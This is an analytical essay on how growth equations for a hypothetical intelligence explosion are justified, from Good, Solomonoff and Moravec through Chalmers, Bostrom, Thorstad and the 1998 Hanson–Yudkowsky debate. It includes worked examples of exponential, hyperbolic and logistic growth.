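# How the functional forms of intelligence explosion growth models are justified

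## What does the form of a growth equation decide?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers model this process with an equation that relates the speed of AI progress to the level AI has already reached. The shape of that equation, called its functional form, largely determines whether improvement peters out, continues at a steady exponential rate, or accelerates beyond exponential growth. Nobody has observed a complete intelligence explosion, so modellers cannot simply copy the form from past cases. They have to justify it on other grounds, some of which are much stronger than others.

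Most writers trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. If each machine improved on its designer by half as much as its designer improved on the machine before, every machine would design a better one, but the series would never get past a fixed level.

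The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how large the returns are when an AI uses its cognitive ability to improve that ability. The paper sketches three answers. If each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power, an amount of work w brings a gain of only log(w), reinvesting that gain adds next to nothing, and the result is a "fizzle". If AI research behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, the result is a gradual "combustion". The case for an "explosion" starts from human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in brainpower.

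### The power-law equation and its solutions

In the simplest models a single number, A, stands for the state of AI. What it measures varies. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that A may represent intelligence itself or, as in much recent work, computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power supplies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the general model as

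dA/dt = f(A)

where dA/dt is the rate at which A changes per unit of time and f can be any function of the current level. Economists usually narrow f down to a power of A:

dA/dt = k A^p

Here k sets the pace of growth and the growth exponent p sets its shape. The exponent is also an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. When A rises by 1 per cent, dA/dt rises by about p per cent. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p, which is 1.74 when p is 0.8, 2 when p is 1, and 2.30 when p is 1.2. Writing f as a power law therefore assumes that the elasticity is the same at every level of A, from today's systems to systems a million times as capable. This is a strong assumption, and the compact notation makes it easy to overlook.

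Starting from a level A₀ at time zero, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ e^(kt) for p = 1

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p)) for any other p

The percentage growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, equals k A^(p−1), so the exponent p determines the kind of growth. When p is 1, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, though A never stops rising. A grows with the square of time if p is one half, in a straight line if p is zero, and more slowly than a straight line if p is negative. When p is above 1, the rate rises without limit as A rises, and this super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential.

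Growth is singular when A also reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-known kind is hyperbolic growth, which the power-law equation produces when p is above 1. All super-exponential growth in that equation is singular, but other equations can produce super-exponential growth that isn't. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), whose solution grows faster than every exponential but stays finite at every date.

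Logistic growth needs one more term, for a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. The yearly gains are largest when A is halfway to the ceiling K, then shrink towards zero. The elasticity of a logistic equation falls from just under 1 to zero at the halfway point and is negative from there on. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed the existing models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He suggests that knowledge might follow a logistic curve if the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts, because the remaining ones become harder to find as the stock runs down.

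### Three exponents worked through

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially increases at a rate of 1 per year, which would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant. Then k is 1, and only the exponent is left to choose.

| Exponent p | Solution A(t) | First doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Thousandfold rise by | Millionfold rise by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1 + 0.2t)^5 | 0.74 years | 2.59 years | year 14.9 | year 74.2 |
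| 1 | e^t | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | year 6.9 | year 13.8 |
| 1.2 | 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5 | 0.65 years | 0.19 years | year 3.7 | year 4.7 |

With the exponent at 1.2, A reaches infinity at year 5. Infinitely many doublings fit into five years because each takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before. The first three take about 0.65, 0.56 and 0.49 years, and the full series of unrounded terms adds up to exactly 5. With the exponent at 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so the total time has no limit and A stays finite at every date.

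At the start, though, the curves are nearly identical. The first doubling comes about five weeks earlier for the highest exponent than for the lowest. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because an observer does not know the exact starting growth rate. An exponential curve that began 7 per cent slower would double at the same time as the curve for 0.8, and one that began 7 per cent faster would double at the same time as the curve for 1.2. Comparing the lengths of the first and second doublings helps, but only if the measurements are good enough to detect a change of roughly 15 per cent. Measurements of AI capability are seldom that good. Ord calls them rough and noisy, and warns that the behaviour of these equations is extremely sensitive near the borderline. By the time the curves are clearly different, much of the growth the modeller wanted to forecast has already happened.

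### Doubt about a number and doubt about the form

A modeller may trust the power law and be unsure only of p. A range of values expresses this parameter uncertainty well. When p is above 1, the model reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the starting growth rate. In the example, exponents of 1.01, 1.1 and 1.3 put that date at year 100, year 10 and year 3.3. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, similarly notes that many decades may pass before the explosion shows when its own, more elaborate model is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Parameter uncertainty can therefore be very wide, but more data will tend to narrow it, and the modeller can report how the forecast changes with p.

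Varying p does not capture uncertainty about the form, because no range of p includes the equations that the modeller left out. Compare the exponential curve with a logistic curve that has the same k and a ceiling at 1,000. The logistic curve takes about nine hours longer to double for the first time, a difference too small for any realistic measurement to detect. At year 6.9 the exponential stands at 1,000 and the logistic at about 500, and the logistic never passes 1,000. Someone who fitted a power law to the early data would report an exponent of almost exactly 1, with a small margin of error, but would mispredict the later growth. The margin of error covers only the exponent, because the fitted equation has no term for a ceiling.

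Ord gives a general reason why early data cannot close this gap. The time A takes to grow from one level to another is the integral of 1/f(A) between those levels, where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A. Growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time, when the integral up to infinity is finite. Measurements cover only the levels that AI has already passed through, and growth could be faster or slower at higher levels. On Ord's account, an elasticity above 1 over some range is therefore limited evidence for an explosion, and local measurements cannot confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of f.

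The assumed form of the equation can also affect how probable a kind of growth seems. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires p to equal exactly 1. By the same reasoning, growth between exponential and singular, such as A log(A) produces, seems too narrow a case to matter. Ord answers that this reasoning rests mostly on the assumed functional form. Anyone who gives A log(A) some chance of being the true equation also gives some chance to growth between exponential and singular.

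The same problem arises in published work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on four AI laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two alternative equations for how computing power and labour combine in research. The margin of error around an estimate from either equation is calculated on the assumption that the equation is correct, so choosing between them requires an argument about how research works.

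### What infinity means in these models

People who work with growth equations rarely take a curve that reaches infinity at year 5 literally, so they need not see it as refuting the equation. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite; modellers typically believe that the equation will stop matching reality before then. Sandberg likewise finds few, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who take a singularity in an equation as a sign that the system it describes will abruptly change regime. Physicists often treat infinities this way, as a sign of where a model must break down and something it left out must take over.

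World population followed a hyperbolic trend for a long time, and the fitted curve reached infinity in 2026. The curve described the earlier growth well enough but failed to predict what came next. Sandberg notes that population had begun to depart from the hyperbola by the 1970s, and the essay *singularity as phase transition* (2011) observed that falling fertility was breaking the trend long before 2026.

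Some economists go further and reject any equation that reaches infinity. Sandberg discusses a paper that proposes two tests for any plausible account of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, and, traced backwards, it must not fall to zero at a finite date. Among power laws, only p = 1 passes both tests. In the worked example, the curve for p = 1.2 becomes infinite at year 5, and the curve for p = 0.8 is zero five years before the start. Sandberg objects that the tests require a highly simplified model to hold for all time, past and future, which nobody has reason to expect. The objection is sound, because a model can fit a stretch of history well and fail outside it. Exponential growth itself usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve.

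But this defence makes the equation's usefulness depend on the level of A at which it stops applying, and that level can't be derived from the equation itself. If the curve for 1.2 holds until A has risen a millionfold, it will have described nearly everything of interest, even though it fails a few months before year 5. If the equation fails at a tenfold rise, the three exponents in the example put that point at 2.9, 2.3 and 1.8 years, and the choice between them hardly matters. A modeller who treats infinity as an idealisation still has to give some reason to think that the equation holds for long enough.

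### What a justification would have to show

Modellers justify their choice of functional form by intuition about the mechanism, historical analogy, derivation from theory, statistical fit or convenience, and often by several of these together.

Many intuitions about the mechanism are too vague to pick out one equation. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", on which an increase of a given size in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increase is measured in absolute units, each generation adds the same amount, and intelligence grows linearly with the number of generations. If it is measured as a percentage, each generation multiplies intelligence by the same factor, and the growth is exponential. To get a date from either reading, one must also specify how long a generation takes.

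A modeller who relies on a historical analogy has to show more than a resemblance between curves: whatever drove growth in the old case must also operate in the new one, and at the same strength. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of relying on past trends alone with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi had calculated from the physics of neutrons and uranium that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, and he controlled it accordingly. The past record of neutron intensity alone would have given him no warning. Yudkowsky therefore asks each side in the debate to state the mechanism it believes in precisely enough that historical evidence could refute it.

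When a growth equation is derived from theory, its form follows from assumptions about researchers, ideas and money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth, which is that the feedback between research fields, together with the feedback from higher output to research funding, outweighs the diminishing returns to ideas. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating other sectors by 5 per cent produces a singularity within six years. But the equations a derivation starts from also have functional forms, and these need to be justified as well as the steps that follow. For example, the economic derivation that Ord sets out assumes a power law from the start and derives only the value of its exponent, p.

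An equation's good fit to the data is little evidence for it if a rival equation fits equally well, as in the early part of the three-exponent example. Ord's standard is that an equation should fit better than equally simple alternatives over a substantial part of the path. Forecasters also need a reason to expect the equation to keep fitting better at levels of A that nobody has yet observed.

Convenience is the most modest reason for choosing an equation, and probably the most common. Ord describes the power law as a "natural and convenient" way to let one adjustable number cover growth both slower and faster than exponential. This is fine if the modeller uses the equation to make assumptions explicit and show how the outcome changes with them, which Sandberg thinks is what such models do best. To test a forecast based on a convenient equation, the modeller can swap in another that is about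 as simple and fits about as well, and see which results change little. In the example above, switching among the three exponents would change the date of the first doubling little, but it would change the date of the thousandfold rise a lot.

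## Where did the first models get their equations?

The earliest models started from the steady fall in the price of computing and projected what would happen once computers did the research behind it. Several of them have the same growth exponent, 2, because they were based on the same interpretation of the history of computing.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on mechanising inductive inference, published an explicit model two decades after Good's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines with roughly human problem-solving ability joining the few thousand people who advance computer science. Two equations describe what happens next:

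dc/dt = s x

d(ln x)/dt = a c

In these equations, c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, with the human community set to 1; x is the computing power a dollar buys; and s is the rate of spending on machines. The first equation is simple accounting, multiplying spending by the computing power each dollar buys. The second makes the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the size of the research community. Solomonoff set the constant a so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he observed at the time, which means a community twice as large would double it every two years.

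Together the equations give

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + s

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the model behaves like a power law with an exponent of 2. The community then reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if the first year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community, 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (Integrating the equation exactly shortens each time by about a tenth of a year.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore adds only about 17 years. Solomonoff's own forecast used the middle case, since he expected ten thousand human-equivalent machines to cost 100 million dollars by about 2025 and assumed spending of 10 million a year.

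He did not expect an infinite community, only one at least a hundred times larger within those 11 years. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since each stage of the decline, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had needed a radically new technology. He admitted that his confidence in undiscovered technologies was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He gave less support for the claim that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. In an afterthought to the article, he suggested that this claim is too cautious, because a machine n times as large should do much more than n times as much science, though he gave no figure. His reason was that the machine's parts share information better than separate people do.

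Many readers know a simpler version, from a passage Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) uses the passage to illustrate a "speed explosion", an idea it credits to Solomonoff. In Yudkowsky's version, computing speed doubles every two subjective years of research. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete by year 4. The exponent is 2 in both versions, but Yudkowsky's researchers get faster, whereas Solomonoff's get more numerous and somebody has to pay for them.

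### Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He argued that minds can test ideas by simulation far faster than natural selection can, and that machines would speed this up again. The essay has no equation. As Sandberg observes, one can formalise its argument as exponential progress with a shrinking doubling time, but whether progress reaches infinity depends on the exact functional form.

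The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several forms. In his first version, which Sandberg summarises, computing power V rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge X, so V = e^X. A fixed number of people add to knowledge at a constant rate, and the result is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate equal to V, and computing power follows dV/dt = V². If people and computers both contribute, the equation is

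dV/dt = V + V²

Under this equation, computing power becomes infinite exactly one ordinary doubling time after computers begin to contribute as much to research as people do. If the ordinary doubling time is two years, then ten years before computing power becomes infinite, computers contribute only about 3 per cent as much as people. Computing power is then growing about 3 per cent faster than it would under Moore's law alone, which is too small a difference to notice in the trend.

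Moravec's exponent of 2 has the same origin as Solomonoff's. Both assumed that a constant workforce produces exponential progress, which gives one power of V, and then made the workforce proportional to V, which gives the second. The argument works only if the number of researchers was constant while Moore's law held, or if their number made no difference.

Moravec thought the assumption that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge was far too optimistic, and looked for the weakest relationship that would still produce a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves a series of cases with algebra software. In the table, x is knowledge, which starts at 1, and the computing power that this knowledge provides sets the speed of research. The first row, added for comparison, has computing power rising only with the logarithm of knowledge.

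| Speed of growth dx/dt | Solution x(t) | Thousandfold rise by | Millionfold rise by | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + log x | no simple formula | 149 | about 73,000 | never |
| x | e^t | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| x^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| x(1 + log x) | exp(e^t − 1) | 2.1 | 2.7 | never |
| x(1 + (log x)²) | exp(tan t) | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| x² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

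Moravec was surprised that merely raising the exponent to 2 produced a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 does so. With a single logarithm, as in Ord's example, growth stays finite and follows a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again.

Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time is a poor guide to how fast it grows. The curve for x(1 + log x) never does, yet it rises a millionfold in about a third of the time that the curve for x^1.1 takes. At time 9.99, just before the x^1.1 curve goes to infinity, its value is 10^30, while the value of the other curve has more than 9,000 digits. A modeller who chooses the finite form because it sounds more moderate may therefore get the faster forecast.

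In his 2001 "law of accelerating returns", the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil modeled knowledge as speeding up technology and technology as adding to knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplied the growth rate by the resources going into computation, which he assumed would also grow exponentially, and got a double exponential. He justified the model with a general account of evolution as positive feedback, in which each stage's methods help to create the next stage and success attracts more investment.

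Sandberg asks why those resources should grow at a fixed pace, regardless of knowledge, when a more knowledgeable economy could presumably spend more on computers. If they rose with even a small power of knowledge, the exponent would exceed 1 and growth would become singular. He thinks any positive feedback would have this effect, but that is slightly too strong, because growth would stay finite if resources rose with the logarithm of knowledge, as in the fourth row of the table.

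Kurzweil settled on roughly that form in a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge. He found it hard to justify theoretically that knowledge grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to a power above 1. A logarithm seemed easier to defend. He said the internet's value to him grows with the logarithm of the number of people on it. If each of n users gets a value of log n, the whole network is worth n log n, rather than the n² given by a popular formula. He thought data might justify a double exponential, and tentatively ruled out anything faster because he considered infinite information unlikely.

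Kurzweil's comparison with the value of a network is the most specific argument for a functional form in the exchange, but it is an analogy. A network's value to its users is a different quantity from the speed at which knowledge produces more knowledge, and Kurzweil gave no reason why the two should follow the same curve. In his other argument, he chooses the equation for the outcome it produces. Sandberg finds the same habit among economists, whose published growth models usually seem to rely on equations chosen to rule out explosive growth.

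### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers set computing prices aside and argued about intelligence directly. His argument begins with a machine more intelligent than any human, which exceeds its creator by some amount δ. If every such machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the sequence eventually gets to superintelligence. The step from each machine to the next rests on the proportionality thesis, which ties gains in intelligence to matching gains in design ability. Chalmers defines δ as a difference but allows that it could be a ratio, which gives the thesis the linear and exponential readings described earlier:

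I(n+1) = I(n) + δ

I(n+1) = (1 + δ) I(n)

where I(n) is the intelligence of the nth machine. If δ is a ratio of 10 per cent, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. If it is a fixed step of 10 per cent of the starting level, the same rise takes 990. To argue that the generations would be short, Chalmers adds the premise that such machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

He acknowledges that the thesis could fail, for instance if the gains halved with each generation. A series that began with a 10 per cent gain would then level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. He responds with one observation, that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is the difference between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

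In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this example is far too little evidence. It samples a single moment, at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then and deny that it will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also thinks that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and nothing shows that he was only slightly better at design than an average person.

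*The Singularity: A Reply* had already answered one objection of this kind, from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who argued that ever smaller improvements converge on a limit. Chalmers responds that his definitions require each step to be at least δ, and that more intelligent systems will find new methods where old ones run out. The first point is logically correct, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that steps of that size will always be available. Chalmers concedes this, saying that he has no knockdown argument and that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which none of his commentators had focused on.

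In the same reply, Chalmers recounts a parody from a teacher at one of his talks. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The parody has the same feedback loop as Good's argument, so any difference in outcome must come from how strongly each round feeds the next.

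The essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff) makes this strength measurable in principle. It treats the proportionality thesis as continuous exponential growth. It sorts possible software improvements by how much they gain per unit of effort, then groups them into tiers that each double the software's quality. A system twice as capable does twice as much work in a day, so doublings keep a steady pace only if each tier takes twice as much effort as the one before. If the required effort rises faster than that, growth is slower than exponential, and if it rises more slowly, growth is super-exponential. Turing's example doesn't show which of these is true.

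### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the growth of intelligence with a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

In the equation dI/dt = O/R, I is intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality), and R is recalcitrance (the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit). The equation is true of every kind of growth because R is defined as effort divided by the speed of progress. It becomes a forecast only when someone specifies how O and R change as intelligence rises. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. With effort still proportional to I, the growth exponent is 2 if recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and growth is linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I.

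Bostrom's explosive scenario assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is intelligence. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures fit the equation dI/dt = (I + I²)/k, where k is about 26 months. This is Moravec's equation for people and computers working together, with an ordinary doubling time of 18 months.

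Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant effort had been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, about the historical pace of Moore's law combined with software advances. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to capacity, as 1/I.

Thorstad disputes both parts of the supposition. He argues that effort was not constant, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He also argues that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that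 on Bostrom's own model the record would not support even exponential growth.

The rise in research effort also counts against Solomonoff and Moravec. If the pace of progress were proportional to the number of researchers, eighteen times the effort should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. But correcting for this would still leave an explosion. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so effort rose roughly as the 0.2 power of the transistor count. If machines supplied effort in proportion to that count, the exponent would drop from 2 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1. Thorstad's conclusion holds for the effort each doubling takes, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort per unit, and the effort per transistor fell enormously.

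Thorstad's case therefore depends mainly on the claim that intelligence improves more slowly than hardware. His evidence is a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This is suggestive, but chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The results on these tasks also don't show how much more research a computer does with twice the computing power, which is the relation the growth equation requires.

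Thorstad also argues more broadly that growth has to be sustained as well as fast. He calls rapid growth over many orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim, which Chalmers and Bostrom support with only a few suggestive considerations. He describes their evidence fairly, but the claim is less extraordinary for exponential growth than for super-exponential growth, since his own transistor figures show half a century of exponential growth. He also examines Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, including faster hardware, larger training datasets and a single decisive software insight. He finds each either plausible but modest or merely a restatement of the hope that recalcitrance will be low. Even if all these reasons for low recalcitrance were sound, they would not justify assuming that it falls as 1/I.

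Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the same variable from the other side. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, just as effort does:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

Here δ is a constant, and all four constants are positive. As I grows, its growth rate approaches α/γ, so the explosion gives way to growth at a constant rate. Benthall argues that a system will make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He complains that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, although Thorstad reports that Bostrom concedes diminishing returns for computer emulations of brains.

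Benthall supports his choice of a straight line for recalcitrance by looking at one skill, prediction, which he treats as Bayesian inference. An isolated system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data, which it must get from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far present systems are from them, and a project that can buy hardware and collect data escapes the hardware and data limits for a time. He says himself that the argument is not decisive, and his straight line is no better supported by measurement than Bostrom's 1/I.

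### The relation nobody tested

Sandberg's survey includes many other shapes that were available by 2009. A "linear takeover", his formalisation of a sketch by Yudkowsky, is at the slow end. Machine intelligence rises in a straight line, but people barely notice differences below the human level, so it seems to leap when it passes through the narrow human range. In another model, an economy that reinvests all its output grows exponentially. In a third, hyperbolic population growth gives way to resource exhaustion or to a double exponential, depending on which limit comes first. Kay Hamacher thought the Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec models ignored competition and coordination, and replaced them with a model of supply and demand in which prices can settle, cycle or become chaotic.

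Sandberg does not count the number of explosive models as evidence for an explosion, because any quantity that feeds back on itself in proportion to its size grows at least exponentially, and a slight advantage of scale usually makes the growth super-exponential. He cares more about whether models with a strong mapping to reality behave this way. One model in the survey has part of such a mapping. Its growth equation is based on measurements of how wealth and innovation vary with the population of real cities, which gave exponents above 1. The equation reaches infinity if resources last, though its creators expect shortages to intervene unless major innovations keep arriving at shorter and shorter intervals.

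The models of machine intelligence had no data comparable to the city data. Solomonoff, Moravec, Kurzweil, Chalmers and Bostrom each described a plausible mechanism in which better machines do more or better research, then assumed how strong the effect would be. None of them tested that assumption, for example by comparing progress in fields or periods with different amounts of research effort.

*Why AI may not foom* includes a calculation that shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed relationship between research and progress. It measures software quality in years of research and supposes that, in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI matches all the world's AI researchers. In its first year the AI adds one year's worth of quality to the existing 80, and quality takes more than half a century to double. Solomonoff's model started from much the same event and reached infinity in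 11 years. He had assumed that a given community of researchers improves computing by a constant percentage each year, while the essay assumed that such a community improves software by a constant amount. Decades of price data supported a constant percentage for computing power, although Solomonoff had not checked how that percentage varied with the number of researchers, but software quality had no agreed unit of measurement.

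## Can a form be trusted because it seems realistic?

The economist Robin Hanson has objected since 1998 to growth equations that people adopt because they seem reasonable. He complains that people who propose explosive equations seldom explain why they prefer them to equally simple equations that don't explode, though he doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

### The exchange on the Extropians list

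In a September 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that would rewrite its own code. More intelligence would let it write more efficient code, which would make it more intelligent on the same hardware. He postulated a point beyond which each gain in intelligence brings another at least as large.

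Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, asked where Yudkowsky got his conclusions, if not by analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Hanson thought human history was a relevant case, because people have been improving their own abilities for a very long time, and he drew three lessons from it. Smarter people make any given improvement more easily, but they have already made the easy ones. The whole economy improves together, rather than one member improving alone. Most growth comes from many small gains because large, easy ones are very rare, so Hanson asked why an isolated AI should find a long run of them.

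Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had designed the system and was explaining how he expected it to work. He saw no comparable case in nature, since evolution optimises people, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself. He called the function "inherently unbalanced" because each gain either is or isn't large enough to sustain self-improvement, so he expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks.

Suppose each gain produces another gain m times as large. The total gain stays finite if m is below 1 and grows without limit if m is 1 or more. The threshold at 1 is real, but growth just above it can still be slow. With m at 1.01 and one round a month, the monthly gain takes almost six years to double. Yudkowsky also treats m as fixed, while Hanson's first lesson implies that m falls as the easy gains run out.

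Two days later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, pointed out that Yudkowsky was using an analogy after all, with the history of AI, which Yudkowsky saw as a few big breakthroughs among many failures. Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. He added that cultures already improve themselves, because they can change what they teach their young. On his reading, growth rates have sometimes risen suddenly in the past, but the level of ability or output has not.

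In reply, Yudkowsky (1998) expressed the difference between AI and earlier growth in equations. He wrote that past progress followed y' = P(evolution) or y' = P(technology), where y' is the speed of progress and P is some function, whereas a self-improving AI would follow y' = P(y). He then said he would bet everything he owned that the AI would not follow this equation, which he offered only to show why other analogies fail. The equation is the same as Ord's general equation, dA/dt = f(A), which covers fizzles and steady growth as well as explosions. Knowing that a system improves itself therefore justifies making its growth rate depend on A, but doesn't determine which function f to use.

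Hanson then found a more definite model on Yudkowsky's website, the series of ever shorter doublings that Chalmers later quoted. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, took it to mean that hardware improves at a rate proportional to the computation devoted to improving it. If that computation includes the thinking of all humanity, the model conflicts with the long period when population grew greatly and computers did not improve. If it includes only hardware research, doublings should have sped up as more people joined the field. Hanson believed that they had not, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone did.

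Bloom and colleagues' later figures on chip research support his claim, but the corrected equation, with an exponent of about 1.8, still explodes.

### An equation that seemed more realistic

By then Yudkowsky had disowned the Moore's law argument. On 24 September he claimed more generally that, for any reasonable f, the equation y' = f(y) gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. In his example, t stands for technology. He wrote that if intelligence is constant, t' = t, which gives exponential growth. If technology also supplies the intelligence, he thought t' = e^t was more realistic, and its solution reaches infinity in finite time.

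Hanson (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, answered that "I think a more realistic model is" is not a sufficiently detailed argument. He also pointed out that the equation has a more general version with adjustable constants, and that for some values substantial growth could still take centuries. With A for technology and his constants reduced to the two that matter, it is

dA/dt = a e^(bA)

Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year. A becomes infinite in year 50 if b is 1, and in year 500 if b is 0.1. In the slower case, A takes 48 years to double and 297 years to reach ten times its starting level, while exponential growth at a constant 2 per cent a year takes 35 and 115 years. A stays below the exponential until the last instant before year 500.

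Yudkowsky's premises don't lead to e^t either. If intelligence sets the percentage growth rate of technology (t), and intelligence equals technology, then technology grows at a rate of t times t, which is Moravec's equation with an exponent of 2. Yudkowsky would get e^t by measuring technology on a logarithmic scale, as he did when he derived the equation again in 2013, but the first half of his 1998 example uses an ordinary scale.

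Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that the new equation was "just as worthless" as his Moore's law argument, and doubted that any simple equation for growth rates had real value. He asked Hanson to consider the feedback itself. Hanson (1998) replied that many systems have feedback but very few grow explosively, so Yudkowsky needed a reason to think AI would be one of the few. Hanson was happy to use simple models, but wanted to know why the explosive ones were better than the others. Yudkowsky had also argued that enough intelligence would lead to nanotechnology, which could turn the whole planet into a computer. Hanson replied that this was about where growth would end, while they were disputing how fast it would get there.

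### A list of ideas to try

Hanson also proposed his own model. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes it in a message of 27 September and welcomes it as the kind of argument he had wanted. In the model, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes the AI 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it evaluates and implements ideas faster, but it tries the most promising ones first, so later successes need more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder.

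He gave no rate at which the work increases. If the first success takes a month and each success makes the AI work 10 per cent faster, a hundredfold improvement needs 49 successes.

| Extra work needed for each further success | Growth exponent p | Time for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.49 | 20 months |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 49 months |
| 15 per cent | 0.53 | 172 months |

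In the first row, the AI becomes infinitely fast after 22 months. The outcome depends on how quickly the work gets harder, as it does for the tiers of improvements in *Why AI may not foom*. Hanson's model therefore allows both explosive and non-explosive growth, and someone would have to measure that rate to choose between them.

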